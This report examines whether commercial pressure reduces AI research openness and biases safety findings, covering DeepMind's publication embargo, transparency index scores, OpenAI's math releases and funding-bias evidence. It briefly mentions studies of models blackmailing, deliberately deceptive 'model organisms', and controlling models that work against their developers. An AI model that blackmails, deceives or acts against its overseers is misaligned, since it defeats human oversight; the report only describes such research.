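Even so, the Astra policy looks more like a security measure than a trade secret presented as one. OpenAI told its rivals roughly what the model could do, delayed the release by some weeks, and accepted that the safeguards would block some legitimate work. The policy's main weakness is that OpenAI assessed the danger, sells the product and decides when the restriction ends. In coordinated disclosure, someone other than the seller sets the deadline. OpenAI could set a date for an outside body to review the restriction without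 giving attackers any useful information.

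## Has AI research become less open?

Most AI research is not dangerous enough to keep secret on security grounds, so if laboratories have become more secretive in general, competition is the likelier reason. Whether they have become more secretive depends partly on what counts as openness. Houssard quotes a strict definition that Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, gave in May 2024 during a quarrel with Elon Musk on X. LeCun wrote that research is science only if it is correct and reproducible, so a publication has to describe it in enough detail, reviewers have to check it, and the community has to be able to read it. A company that posts papers on its own website but never sends them to reviewers falls short of this definition, even if it hides nothing.

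### Papers that came with code

Houssard's study of AI papers and their code bears on the part of LeCun's definition about reviewers. Houssard started with about 130,000 entries from Papers with Code, a website that linked papers to their code, and kept 9,253 on language processing, computer vision, classifiers and the older field of expert systems. Houssard classed a team as academic if all its members worked for universities, governments or non-profits, industrial if they all worked for companies, and mixed if it included both. The affiliations came from a bibliographic database or, failing that, from the papers themselves. About 80% of the papers were academic, 15.5% mixed and 5% industrial.

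Houssard reports that 23.2% of the academic papers became "fully published", compared with 14.3% of the mixed papers and 4.7% of the industrial ones. Houssard doesn't define the term, but it seems to mean that a preprint, a version posted before peer review, later appeared in a journal or another reviewed venue. Every paper in the sample was already free to read online, with its code, so the industrial figure doesn't show that companies hide 95% of their research. Even the academic figure looks low for a field that publishes mainly at reviewed conferences, so the database may have missed many conference versions.

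Judging by the figures, company researchers seem to have less use for peer review, which makes sense because their careers depend on it less. Papers with an industry author also took longer to get from preprint to publication, averaging 1.17 years compared with 0.97 for purely academic papers.

Industry compares better on code. Companies' shared code came with documentation and worked examples more often than academics' did, and more people worked on it. Someone trying to reproduce a result may get further with an unrefereed paper whose code is well documented than with a refereed paper whose code is unexplained.

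Houssard also measured topic variety with Shannon entropy, *H* = −Σ *p* log *p*, where *p* is each topic's share of the total. Entropy is high when papers are spread evenly over many topics, and academic papers scored higher than industrial ones in all four areas. Papers with even one industrial author also combined topics in more conventional ways, which is one of the similarities between mixed and industrial teams described earlier. So a company's habits, including its lower rate of full publication, seem to extend to the academics who work with its staff.

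Houssard compared kinds of team rather than earlier and later years, so these findings can't show whether AI research has become less open. They also can't show that working with a company causes academics to skip peer review, since academics who care least about journals may be the most willing to work with companies. More fundamentally, the sample includes only papers whose authors released both the paper and the code, so it leaves out whatever companies kept to themselves. The record also stopped growing when Meta, which owned Papers with Code, closed the site in 2025.

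### Stricter rules at DeepMind, cuts at Meta

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its scientists to publish. The newspaper relied on seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) reproduces part of the article. The excerpt describes a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI and reports that researchers often had to convince several staff members that a paper was worth publishing. One researcher said they could not imagine the company releasing the transformer papers today.

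A six-month embargo slows other scientists down, but they eventually get the result. Two other reported practices are worse for safety research. Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports scientists' claims that DeepMind held back work showing weaker performance by Google's own models, as well as work on weaknesses in OpenAI's. According to ITdaily's *Gemini Above All*, DeepMind blocked papers on other companies' systems to avoid seeming hostile. Rival laboratories have reason to expose one another's faults, but if these accounts are right, DeepMind passed up at least one chance to do so.

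The sources were anonymous, and some had a grievance, since researchers who can't publish find it hard to get another research job. But DeepMind acknowledged that its policy had changed. It said it still shared a great deal of research with academics, so the disagreement is over how much it withholds.

A company can also reduce open research by reassigning the people who do it. AlphaFold2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, has had more than two million users in 190 countries. In July 2026 the Financial Times found that most of the AlphaFold papers' original authors had changed jobs within the company over the previous year, according to PYMNTS's *Google Reshuffles Nobel-Winning DeepMind AI Team*.

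Meta did something similar more abruptly. For a decade its Fundamental AI Research unit, which LeCun founded, was the best-known example of a company laboratory run on academic lines. In October 2025 Meta announced cuts to the unit. Stanford HAI's *Universities Must Reclaim AI Research for the Public Good* (2025) called them drastic, and also complained that company laboratories increasingly prefer blog posts to peer-reviewed papers. The four Stanford institute directors who wrote it were arguing for more support for universities like their own, so they had a reason to make industry's retreat sound complete. Cutting a unit is also different from forbidding its members to publish, although both leave outsiders with fewer papers.

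### What companies disclose about their models

Since 2023, researchers at Stanford and other universities have tracked how open the developers of large general-purpose models are about their products. Their Foundation Model Transparency Index scores each developer on a hundred yes-or-no questions about matters such as training data, computing power, risk tests and how customers use the product. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) reports that the average score rose and then fell almost to where it began.

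| Edition | Companies | Average score | Source of the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | 37 | Public documents that the index team collected |
| 2024 | 14 | 58 | Reports that companies wrote for the index |
| 2025 | 13 | 41 | Company reports for seven, public documents for six |

As the last column shows, the three scores don't measure quite the same thing. Much of the improvement in 2024 came from new facts that companies revealed when asked directly. In 2025, six companies sent no report. The team rewrote the questions and raised the standard for several of them, as Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains. It also added four companies, including xAI and Midjourney, which tied for the lowest score, 14.

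Individual companies make a better comparison, because they all faced the same new questions. Between 2024 and 2025, Amazon lost two points, Anthropic five, Google six and OpenAI fourteen. Meta fell from 60 to 31, and Mistral, a French developer, lost 37 points. Mistral was one of the six that sent no report, but so was Anthropic, so the missing report alone doesn't explain the size of Mistral's fall. The clearest evidence of declining openness is that some companies stopped disclosing facts they had disclosed before. In 2024, for example, AI21 Labs reported the computing power, energy and carbon emissions of its training, but it left them out a year later.

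The average therefore exaggerates the decline, but some companies did become less open. IBM's score of 95, the highest in the index's history, shows that they had a choice. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all finished in the middle. Wan and colleagues suspect that large companies want to avoid an embarrassing score but see nothing to gain from a high one.

Large AI companies have shown the same indifference to the EU's AI Act, which requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) reports finding no summary from OpenAI, Google or xAI in March 2026. It found five from smaller or more open projects, four of which met the legal standard. The best came from Apertus, a Swiss public model, so lack of money can't be what is stopping the large companies.

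Models that anyone can download are the best evidence against a general decline in openness. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that by September 2026 the strongest of them scored only three points below the best closed model on a widely used index. But none of the sixteen notable open releases that Mozilla examined fully documented its training data. Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026), a summary of Stanford's AI Index, reports that developers also rarely share training code. Someone who finds a strange behaviour in a downloaded model can usually study it at length without learning what in the model's training caused it.

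### 722 manuscripts from a private model

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by a model that it had not released and did not name. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the manuscripts form 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation in which OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems. Many of the proofs are also written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step.

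In some ways this release was very open. Anyone could read the manuscripts, and errors soon came to light. The next day OpenAI withdrew three because of a sign error and revised fourteen others, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*. OpenAI's policy is to keep earlier versions public. Publication had already exposed faults in August, when OpenAI released ten results from GPT-6 Astra, which was also unreleased at the time. Experts who read those papers told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent work without properly citing them.

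OpenAI had also begun to report how many problems the model attempted. Its August announcement, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, presented a "selection" of results. The programmer and blogger Willison (2026) noticed that OpenAI claimed to have spent less than $2,000 on each solution but didn't say how many other problems it had spent as much on without solving them. The October figure of 4,000 partly addresses that complaint. Readers still can't calculate a success rate from it, because several manuscripts can concern one problem and, as International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports, OpenAI published only the results it judged significant enough.

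OpenAI posted hundreds of results on major math problems but did not release the model, the prompts or the computing time for each problem. A panel of mathematicians OpenAI had consulted wanted companies to disclose the prompts and computing costs, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. OpenAI told Scientific American that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, replied that people should treat such claims as unverified until OpenAI releases the model and others can replicate the results.

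Sutherland's objection applies to the claim about the model. The theorems can still stand, because a mathematician can check a proof without seeing the model. Safety findings can rarely be checked this way, because they are usually about the model itself. If OpenAI published 722 reports that its unreleased model had behaved well, outsiders could not verify them just by reading them.

The arrangement has gone wrong even in mathematics. In September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, along with a proof in Lean. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge found that the Lean code does not match the paper. Hansen thinks the code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs. On October 26, OpenAI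 announced that its model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, part of another famous problem, but withheld the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists examined it.

The committee sensibly wanted to be convinced that the proof was correct before releasing it, but it would have been better if OpenAI had delayed the announcement too. In Merton's account, scientists earn credit by giving their findings away, but OpenAI claimed credit for the proof when only a small group could read it.

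Mathematicians have also objected to the private use of such models, even when the results are open. According to The Indian Express' *'Mathematicians did not ask for this'*, the panel that advised OpenAI warned of a "two-tier system" in which laboratories get ahead of everyone else. Willison quotes a related worry from the mathematician Terence Tao: mathematicians have a reason to stop sharing promising ideas if a rumour that someone is working on a problem can prompt a huge AI effort to solve it. A laboratory could then make a field more secretive even if it published everything its model produced.

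### Disputes over withheld findings

Outsiders usually learn that a finding was withheld only when there is a dispute over it. The best-known dispute involves Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who co-led Google's AI ethics team until December 2020. She and her co-authors had written a paper warning that large language models use a lot of energy, absorb prejudices from the internet and can mislead people with fluent text. Google told her to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google employees from it.

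By her account, she asked who had objected and why, and said she would arrange a date to leave if Google did not meet her conditions, and Google then dismissed her at once. Jeff Dean, who ran Google's AI research, said the company had accepted her resignation. He also said that she had shared the paper a day before the deadline, although internal review needed two weeks, and that the paper ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased.

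Gebru and Google disagree about whether she resigned and whether the paper was good enough, but they agree that Google did not want its name on that version of a paper critical of a technology it was developing. Dean's complaint about missing references may have been fair, but a conference has its own reviewers to catch that kind of fault. The paper passed their review and appeared in March 2021, with Gebru as one of its authors. Google had failed to suppress the findings, and the quarrel brought them far more readers. It is harder to know what Google's remaining researchers decided not to write afterwards.

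In late 2025 four people told Wired that OpenAI had become reluctant to publish research on the harm AI might do to the economy, and that this had contributed to at least two departures. Tom Cunningham, one of those who left, wrote in a parting message that his team was torn between rigorous analysis and acting as the company's de facto advocacy arm, according to beSpacific's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company's Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy*, which reposts part of the Wired article.

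OpenAI replied that it had hired a chief economist and widened its research to cover AI's uses, benefits and effects on society. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, had told staff in a memo that the company must act as a responsible leader and "take agency for outcomes", as Briefly's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company's Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy* summarizes it. That principle is reasonable for running a company but risky for deciding what to publish, because a bleak forecast about jobs could seem irresponsible even if it was accurate.

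The reply also doesn't answer the charge, since a company can study more subjects and still hold back some of the results. But the charge is also hard to assess, because no withheld OpenAI paper has surfaced and outsiders can't tell whether managers stopped sound or weak research. Gebru's paper, by contrast, is public, so readers can judge whether Google had good reason to object.

A third case, closer to AI safety, is that of Miles Brundage, who led OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, which advised on how prepared the company and the world were for much more capable AI. When he left in October 2024, he wrote that a company could reasonably set some limits on publishing and that he had helped write OpenAI's, but that they had become too much for him. He also said that OpenAI was disbanding his team (Fortune, 2024). Brundage did not claim that OpenAI had suppressed any particular result. His departure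 suggests a less visible effect, in which researchers who want to write freely leave and those who remain have less to disagree about.

### Are safety findings released more freely?

Laboratories seem to guard their methods for making models more capable most closely, as DeepMind's embargo suggests. They publish methods for studying safety more readily. Anthropic released code for its blackmail tests and for the lens it used to look inside Claude. Companies lose less by publishing a better way to catch a model lying, because it gives rivals little commercial advantage.

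Companies often release a model before publishing its safety test results. When Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, it published the model's scores on tests of ability. Two weeks later it had still not published a model card, its equivalent of a system card. A spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that Google had tested the model before release and that more safety information was "forthcoming". If that statement was accurate, Google had safety results at launch but published only the results that helped to sell the model. Nolan (2025) reported in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* that sixty British lawmakers signed an open letter that August accusing the company of breaking its safety commitments. OpenAI also published the system card for its Deep Research tool weeks after launch.

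These are a handful of examples from a few companies, and some findings belong in both categories. In September 2026, for example, OpenAI published preliminary measurements of how much its AI agents were contributing to the company's research, and hoped to "encourage a norm of public disclosure". An AI system that can help build its successor worries people who fear losing control of AI, but it also attracts investors.

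Finding out whether safety research really comes out more freely would require knowing what the laboratories finished but never released. Medicine has a record of this kind, because American drug companies must register trials with the Food and Drug Administration if they want to use them to get a drug approved. In 2008 Erick Turner, a psychiatrist who had once worked at the agency, and his colleagues compared its files on twelve antidepressants with the published literature. The agency had judged 38 of the 74 trials positive, and 37 of those were published. Of the other 36, 22 were never published and 11 were published in a way that made the drug look effective, so nearly every trial in the journals appeared to have succeeded.

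A laboratory could keep a similar record by entering each study when it assigns staff and computing power to it. The entry would state the question and whether it concerned safety or capability. The laboratory would later add whether the study was finished, whether the result was welcome, and whether it published, delayed or stopped the study, and why. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that 80% of finished safety studies were published within a year, compared with 40% of capability studies. Safety research would then be more open than capability research. But if 95% of the reassuring safety studies were published and only half of the alarming ones, readers would still get a false picture of how safe the models were.

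AI researchers try too many small ideas in a week to register them all. A practical rule would require them to register any study that led to an internal report or that managers used in deciding whether to release a model. Laboratories could send titles that would help an attacker or a competitor to a confidential reader and publish only the totals. Laboratories that review papers before publication could start with the requests and decisions already on file, though these records would omit studies that researchers never submitted because they expected a refusal.

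## Does commercial money change what is studied and found?

Money can shape research long before anyone writes a paper, so a laboratory can publish everything it finds and still leave readers with a distorted picture. Money can influence which questions researchers study, help some researchers prosper so that their methods spread through the field, and bias the result of a particular study. Critics of corporate science often treat these effects as one, although the evidence for them varies a great deal.

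### What companies pay for

In *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, Gnewuch and Ruas (2025) examined 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences to measure how much of the research companies fund. They counted a paper as industry-funded if its acknowledgements named a company as a funder. The industry-funded share rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. Between 2018 and 2022, companies funded about 10% of the papers, and public or non-profit bodies funded 51%. The rest named no funder.

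The true share is probably higher, since authors sometimes forget to acknowledge a funder. Papers that Google employees write as part of their jobs may also list no funder and so count as unfunded.

The industry-funded papers had a median of 86 citations, compared with 44 for papers with public or charitable funding and 10 for unfunded ones. Gnewuch and Ruas also report that 12% of industry-funded papers had a high impact, compared with 4% and 2% for the other groups. The medians are a fairer comparison than these percentages, which seem to come from dividing each group's h-index (the largest number *h* such that *h* papers have at least *h* citations each) by its number of papers. On that measure, an industry-funded paper needed 570 citations to count as high-impact, while a publicly funded one needed 893.

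The paper's title also claims that industry-funded research is more insular, meaning that it mostly cites other industry-funded research. The effect is small. The share of citations going to industry-funded papers was two percentage points higher in industry-funded papers than the average for all three groups, and the other two groups favoured their own papers even more.

Differences in subject were modest too. The ten most cited fields received 77% of the citations in industry-funded papers, 75% in publicly funded ones and 72% in unfunded ones. Papers with public or charitable money leaned more towards theory. These differences agree with Houssard's finding that company researchers cover a narrower range of topics, but they hardly suggest that company money has transformed AI research as a whole. The study has no separate figures for safety, and its data stop in 2022, just as chatbots were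 becoming a large business.

### Which dangers get studied

Two other studies looked specifically at safety research, but they define it differently. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) counted technical work on developing AI systems that are "unlikely to pose large-scale misuse or accident risks". That would include a paper on stopping a model from helping to make a biological weapon, but not one on racial bias in hiring software.

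One review counted 80 safety papers by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI from January 2022 to July 2024. Thirty-one were about making better use of human feedback, which is used to train chatbots to give answers people approve of. Nineteen were about interpretability, ten about making models behave reliably in unusual situations, and nine about testing for dangerous abilities. Only one was about "model organisms", models that researchers deliberately make deceptive or otherwise harmful to study them. None was mainly about the dangers of several AI systems interacting, or about controlling a model that may be working against its developer.

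Delaney and colleagues explained this pattern by asking whether each kind of research would improve a company's reputation, help it comply with regulation or make its products more useful. Human feedback does all three, because it makes a chatbot less offensive and more helpful. A model organism does little to improve the product, and it may alarm the public, encourage regulation and give people who sue the company evidence that it knew of a danger. Delaney and colleagues therefore expected companies to keep neglecting model organisms, along with interactions between AI systems and new designs that would be safe from the start.

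Anthropic's 2025 blackmail study makes the prediction about model organisms look doubtful. It tested ordinary models, so it wasn't strictly about model organisms, but it carried the same risks of alarm and regulation. The count also missed relevant work that DeepMind had published on interacting AI systems, and the idea of controlling untrusted models was still new in 2024. More importantly, a study of three companies can't show whether commercial money caused the neglect or whether universities neglected the same subjects.

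Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, did compare companies with universities. They defined safety research much more broadly, as any research that identifies or reduces harm from AI or makes models more reliable, before or after release, so work on bias and false answers counted. They used an OpenAI model to sort 9,439 papers on generative AI published by five companies and six American universities between January 2020 and March 2025. Of these, 1,178 met their definition.

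Safety made up 16% of the companies' papers, compared with 12% of the universities'. But the companies concentrated on training models to behave as intended and on testing them before release, and left research on bias almost entirely to academics.

Strauss and colleagues then searched titles and abstracts for words related to harm after release and risky uses such as medicine. They found them in 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers. Companies and universities differ more on individual topics than in these totals. The table shows the papers on each topic as a share of all the generative AI papers each group wrote.

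| Topic | University papers per 1,000 | Company papers per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 15 | 5 |
| Medicine | 15 | 6 |
| Finance | 10 | 6 |
| Flattery, persuasion and addiction | 4 | 4 |
| Auditing and disclosure | 4 | 5 |
| False answers and coding errors | 8 | 16 |

Companies wrote about false answers and coding errors twice as often as universities did, and about misinformation a third as often. This fits Yue's model, because accuracy helps sell a chatbot, while misinformation mostly harms people who aren't paying for it. However, the numbers behind the table are small (eight company papers on misinformation, for example), and a keyword search will miss papers that use other terms.

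Commercial incentives alone do not easily explain the low figure for universities, because most professors have no AI product to protect. Strauss and colleagues also blame an "x-risk" ideology, a concern with threats to human survival that they think spread from companies to universities. They also give the simpler explanation that academics lack the data. A professor can test a model in a laboratory, but only the company can see what happens in millions of real conversations. Companies may therefore limit the questions academics ask, even without funding them.

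Counting papers can't show whether the neglect is a mistake, because that depends on which dangers matter most. Someone who thinks AI could escape human control will see the companies' emphasis on training and testing as sensible, but someone more worried about people who already use chatbots for medical advice won't.

### Favouring researchers without corrupting them

Company money can also affect which researchers succeed. In *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (2017), the philosophers Holman and Bruner describe how a company can shift a whole literature without changing anyone's mind, just by funding researchers whose honest methods already tend to give favorable results.

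One example is a group of drugs for irregular heartbeat. In the 1970s cardiologists hoped that making the heartbeat regular would prevent heart attacks. Bernard Lown of Harvard, who proposed the idea, warned that the drugs could make some patients worse, and his group judged the drugs by whether patients survived. Joel Morganroth and others judged them by whether the heartbeat became regular, which they could find out in days or weeks instead of years.

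Drug companies preferred to work with researchers like Morganroth. They arranged for him to chair a conference on how the Food and Drug Administration should evaluate such drugs, and their money helped him and similar researchers publish a great deal. Another cardiologist, Winkle, lost his company contracts after he noticed potentially deadly side effects and began testing more rigorously. In 1989 a large randomized trial showed that the drugs greatly increased the risk of death. By then the drugs had killed tens of thousands of people, perhaps hundreds of thousands.

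Morganroth held the same views before companies paid him, and several industry-funded researchers helped lead the trial that exposed the danger. Holman and Bruner conclude that the field became biased even though each researcher may have been honest.

A company can lower the share of studies that find a product harmful, without anyone cheating, by funding more studies that use a method less likely to find harm. Suppose, using invented numbers, that fifty studies use a method that finds harm 30% of the time and fifty use one that finds it 10% of the time. Fifteen studies in the first group and five in the second report harm, or 20% overall. If a company then pays for fifty more studies by the second method, 25 of the 150 studies report harm, and the share falls to 16.7%.

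The change can grow over time, because productive researchers train more students. If the next generation takes up the two methods in proportion to the number of studies done with each, and the company again doubles the output of the second group, the figure falls to 14%. It falls to about 12% after one more round and approaches 10% with further rounds.

Holman and Bruner built a computer model of this process. Twenty simulated scientists choose between a drug and no treatment. 45% of patients recover with the drug and 50% recover without it. The scientists test whichever option they think is better and revise their beliefs using their own results and their colleagues'. Each scientist's method has a slant that can make the drug look better or worse than it is. Now and then a scientist leaves, and a newcomer copies the method of someone who remains. The chance of copying scientist *k* is *E*ₖ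 / Σ*E*, where *E*ₖ is the number of trials that *k* runs and Σ*E* is the total for everyone.

In Holman and Bruner's model, a company gives extra trials to any scientist whose method makes its drug look good enough. This funding made the group less likely to settle on the better choice, and larger sums reduced its chances further. The money had no such effect when all the scientists used the same method, because the company had nobody to favour. Holman and Bruner designed the model so that money could not influence what the scientists believed. It shows that choosing whom to fund can mislead a field on its own, but not how often this happens.

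Companies could influence the findings of AI safety research by choosing which researchers to support, because researchers disagree about methods. They disagree, for instance, about how thoroughly to test a model before concluding that it lacks a dangerous ability. One team may ask it a fixed list of questions, while another spends weeks trying different prompts and tools. A company that gave early access only to teams using fixed lists would get more reassuring reports, even if every report was sincere. Jobs, computing credits and gifts to universities could have the same effect if companies gave them out in the same way.

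Nobody has shown that frontier laboratories choose researchers in this way. They also have a reason to prefer demanding testers, since a fault that a lenient test misses may embarrass the company after release.

Evidence from research on social media is more worrying. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) examined 295 papers in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. For 49% of the papers, at least one author had recently worked for, received money from or collaborated with staff of Meta, Google, Microsoft or X. Only 20% of the papers disclosed a tie.

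A tenth of the authors accounted for 79% of the total years of company funding and collaboration, and authors with six or more papers in the sample almost always had an industry tie. Some academics with recent industry ties also decided, as editors, what others could publish. They handled about a third of the papers that had an academic editor. Papers with industry ties received roughly twice as much attention as those without. They were most common in research on why people share misinformation and least common in research on how the platforms work.

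This looks like industrial selection, but it could have other causes. Companies may seek out scientists who are already successful, and scientists who write more papers have more co-authors and so more chances of a tie to a company. The definition of a tie is also broad, since one paper written with a Microsoft employee counted. Whatever their origin, the ties could influence the field, because the scientists who have them write many of its best-known papers and judge other people's work.

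### Do sponsors get better results?

The best evidence that money affects results comes from medicine. In 2017 Andreas Lundh and colleagues published a review for Cochrane, an organization that assesses medical evidence. The review combined 75 studies covering more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. Trials sponsored by the makers of a drug or device were about 27% more likely than other trials to report that it worked, and about 34% more likely to reach a favourable conclusion. Flaws that standard checks of trial methods can detect did not explain these differences.

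*How Basic Scientists Help the Pharmaceutical Industry Market Drugs* explains that an earlier version of the review also found that sponsored studies were less likely to report harm. The 2017 data were too uncertain to confirm this.

A sponsor can get a favourable result by comparing its drug with a weak alternative or by withholding trials that fail. Favourable results may also have an innocent explanation, because companies pay for large trials mainly when they expect a drug to work. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* found that results favoured the sponsor in 92% of trials funded only by industry and 80% of those with mixed funding. That difference may arise because companies are more willing to pay the whole cost of testing a promising drug, and the comparison had no group without industry money.

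Industry-sponsored studies don't always report larger benefits. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies*, a review of animal research on cholesterol-lowering drugs, found larger benefits in the studies without industry money. Yet 18 of the 19 sponsored papers drew favourable conclusions, compared with 21 of the 28 others. Perhaps a company wants accurate results from animals before it pays for a human trial, but also wants to describe its drug favourably.

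An AI company could have the same mixture of motives, and combine honest internal tests with flattering public reports.

The medical findings apply more to some kinds of safety research than to others. Testing a finished model before release is a lot like a drug trial, because the seller assesses its own product and a bad result may delay the sale. Interpretability is closer to basic science, where the evidence from medicine is weaker.

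The medical reviews could also compare many company trials with independent trials that used similar measures. AI safety has few such pairs of studies, and no measure as clear as whether a patient died. There is therefore little direct evidence that company money biases AI safety results, and it consists mostly of accounts such as the scientists' claims that DeepMind blocked unflattering papers. This lack of evidence is only weakly reassuring, because bias would be hard to detect with so few independent studies.

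### Easy tests for benefits, hard tests for harms

Results can be biased even when the data are accurate. In *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025), Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues show that Meta's published research used different standards of proof for the benefits and harms of its products. The standards concern the p-value, the probability of a result at least as strong as the observed one if the product had no effect. Researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05.

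In a study of how Facebook affects well-being, Meta's researchers counted benefits as significant if the p-value was below 0.1. In another, on whether Facebook encouraged people to vote, they used the usual threshold of 0.05. Meta and outside academics later studied the 2020 American election under stricter rules. They found that leaving the platform reduced votes for Donald Trump by 2.6%, with a p-value of 0.015. The p-value rose to 0.076 after they adjusted for the number of outcomes tested, so they did not count the effect as significant. Without that adjustment, the effect would have met either of the thresholds Meta had used for benefits.

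The adjustment was good practice, because a team that tests twenty outcomes at the 0.05 level should expect one false positive even if nothing has changed. The studies had different authors and came out years apart, so the contrast doesn't prove that anyone chose a threshold to suit Meta. But a reader who adds up the published findings will still get too favourable an impression, because the studies used a looser threshold for benefits than for possible harms.

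AI companies could create a similar imbalance by varying the number of tries they allow. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of completing a task on each independent try. It scores 10% if testers give it one try, but about 65% (1 − 0.9¹⁰) if they give it ten and count any success. A company that reported coding ability after ten tries and hacking ability after one would make its model look cleverer and safer than a consistent test would. Readers can spot this if the company states the number of tries for each test.

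Companies can also influence the conditions of a study. During the election research, Meta introduced 63 temporary measures that reduced the amount of harmful content on the platform. Reviewers and editors did not know about these measures. An AI company could similarly let outsiders study its chatbot during a period of unusually close monitoring.

Another method is to fund sound research that draws attention away from the product. Coca-Cola paid for studies of exercise and obesity, and technology companies have supported many studies of why users share false news, which threaten them less than studies of their own algorithms. Something similar may be happening in AI. Strauss and colleagues observe that when AI companies report on risks, they write almost entirely about malicious users and say little about harm from ordinary commercial use, such as dependence encouraged by a companion chatbot.

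### Shares and conflict-of-interest statements

Many company researchers also have a financial stake in how the public receives their findings. At OpenAI and Anthropic, shares are a large part of many employees' pay, and the value of those shares depends mainly on their employer's AI models. A scientist at Google DeepMind is more likely to own shares in Alphabet, which also earns a lot from advertising, so an unfavorable safety paper should affect the share price less.

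If a researcher owns shares worth $2 million and publishing a finding would reduce their value by 1%, publication would cost her $20,000. Few papers could affect a company's value that much, but one that delayed its flagship model might. Shares also give employees a reason to look for dangerous faults, since a disaster could make the shares worthless, but less reason to publish a fault that the company can quietly repair.

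An expected stock-market listing could strengthen these incentives. Reuters reported in October 2025 that OpenAI was preparing for one, and the Financial Times reported in December 2025 that Anthropic had hired lawyers to prepare for its own. Employees of a private company can usually sell shares only when the company arranges a sale. After a listing they can sell on the open market, though often only after a wait of several months, and bad news during that wait would be especially expensive for them. However, a listed company has to tell investors about serious risks to its business, and they can sue if it misleads them. A listing might therefore lead a company to disclose some safety problems it would have kept secret while private, at least those that threaten profits.

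A company can also use shares to discourage criticism directly. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to disparage it, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left over safety concerns, refused to sign, although he expected this to cost him most of his family's wealth. OpenAI then said it had never taken back anyone's earned shares, and it released most former employees from the promise.

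Academic journals in medicine have long expected authors to declare financial interests, but AI conferences took up the practice late. Hagendorff and Meding (2020), in *Ethical Considerations and Statistical Analysis of Industry Involvement in Machine Learning Research*, searched 10,772 papers from three major conferences between 2015 and 2019. Only three contained an explicit conflict-of-interest statement. Yet each year 15% to 20% of the papers written entirely by academics mentioned a company in their acknowledgements. The search looked for particular phrases and so may have missed other wording, but it can't have missed enough to change the picture. (Hagendorff and Meding also found that industry papers were no less likely than academic ones to discuss social impact.)

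NeurIPS, one of the three conferences, began asking authors to declare their funding and competing interests in 2020. Such rules do not guarantee full disclosure. Bak-Coleman and colleagues found recent industry ties in 42% of the social media papers whose authors stated that they had no competing interests. They suspect the real figure is higher because, of the years of company funding they could trace for journal editors, only 14% appeared in public records.

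Honest disclosure has its own drawbacks. Hagendorff and Meding cite experiments in which experts who disclosed a conflict of interest felt freer to exaggerate, while listeners discounted their advice too little and sometimes trusted it more. Readers also learn rather little from disclosure by company employees. A reader who sees "Anthropic" under an author's name already knows about the conflict, but not whether the author owns shares worth a thousand dollars or ten million.

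### Other funders have interests too

Defenders of commercial research reply that every funder wants something. Governments want their own companies to succeed and their priorities to come first. When Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, it said the institute would focus on crime and national security, not freedom of speech. Charitable donors have convictions, and one who fears that AI will destroy humanity will naturally fund people who share that fear. Even the Strauss study, which is critical of this outlook, depended on foundations, including the Omidyar Network, which eBay's founder and his wife created.

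The reply is correct that industrial selection doesn't require an industry. In the invented example, a worried donor could double the number of studies using the method that finds harm 30% of the time, which would raise the share of all studies reporting harm from 20% to 23.3%. The example doesn't show which method is right, so the donor may be correcting a bias or creating one.

If the donor and the company each double the group they favour, the share returns to 20%. This is an argument for having funders with opposing interests, but the balance depends on how much each one spends. If the company quadruples its group while the donor doubles the other, the share is 16.7% again. Companies also control access to their models, which a charity can't replace by spending more.

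Funders' interests also differ in kind. A charity worried about AI wants people to take the problem seriously, and it can usually accept a finding that one particular model is safe. A company about to release that model has much more at stake in the result. A government can be in the same position if it wants to use the model for its army or police, so public money is not always more neutral than commercial money.

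Independent money can make the bias worse. Holman and Bruner added a public funder to their simulation and had it support the most productive scientists, as many real agencies try to do. The group then did worse, because the company's money had already made its favourites more productive, and the public funder rewarded them again. The group did better when the public funder ignored any work the company had paid for.

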